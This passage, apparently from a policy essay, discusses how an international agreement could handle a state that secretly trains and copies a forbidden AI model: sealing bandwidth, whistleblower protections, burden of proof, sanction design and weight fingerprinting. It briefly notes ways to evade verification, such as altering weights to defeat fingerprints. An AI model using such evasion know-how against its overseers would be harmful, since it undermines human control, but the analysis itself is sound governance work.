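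The best time to prevent copying is therefore before the finding. If inspectors seal the warehouse on the day of the complaint and limit its outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, a 200-gigabyte copy would take more than 18 days to leave, giving the inspectors time to notice. The seal would not recover a copy that had already left. MIRI's drafts already allow limits on the bandwidth between chips and their data centre's network, though the purpose there is to distinguish permitted use of models from forbidden training.

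Inspectors depend mainly on people to tell them about copies that have already left. Scher and colleagues would void any contract that stops a whistleblower from reporting a violation and would require states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An engineer who knows where B keeps a copy might then come forward. If nobody does, B may be telling the truth, or it may have told very few people about the copy.

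### What B should have to prove

The Appellate Body also considered which side is in a position to prove a given point. B is better placed than A to prove whether copies of a model remain, because A cannot search every drive in B's territory. But even if B deleted every copy, it could not prove that none exist. If A may keep its sanction until B proves this, the sanction will never end, and B will have no reason to surrender its chips or let inspectors in.

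The earlier formula for weighing errors leads to the same problem. If lifting the sanction too early would be nine times as harmful as keeping it on a compliant B, A should lift it only once A puts the chance of a hidden copy below 10%. After a full inspection, A might still put that chance at 30%, and more visits to the warehouse would not reduce it much.

The agreement could avoid this by making the most severe part of the sanction depend only on what B can prove. Trade restrictions and the suspension of A's own limits would end once inspectors certified that B had stopped the run, surrendered the required chips, and destroyed the drives. Added monitoring would continue for longer, to make a hidden copy harder to use. People who think a single copy could be catastrophic will find this too lenient, but they would have to explain why a permanent sanction would make B more likely to give the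 copy up.

The monitoring could have an end date if forbidden models became outdated. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match B's run of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 2.1 years. But MIRI's drafts restrict the research that produces such improvements. The better those restrictions worked, the longer B's model would keep its advantage and the longer inspectors would have to stay.

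Some governments might prefer to give A a copy of B's model. This would remove B's lead without anyone having to prove that the model was deleted, and it might satisfy a government that cares mainly about the balance of power. But if the model is dangerous, sharing it would double the number of states that hold it.

Sanctions could resume without a new dispute over the original run if a hidden copy of the model turned up after they had ended. Inspectors would need a way to recognise the model, and B could defeat a simple digital fingerprint by changing a few of the weights. A direct comparison of the weights would be harder to defeat, but the agency would have to keep and guard its own copy of the forbidden model.
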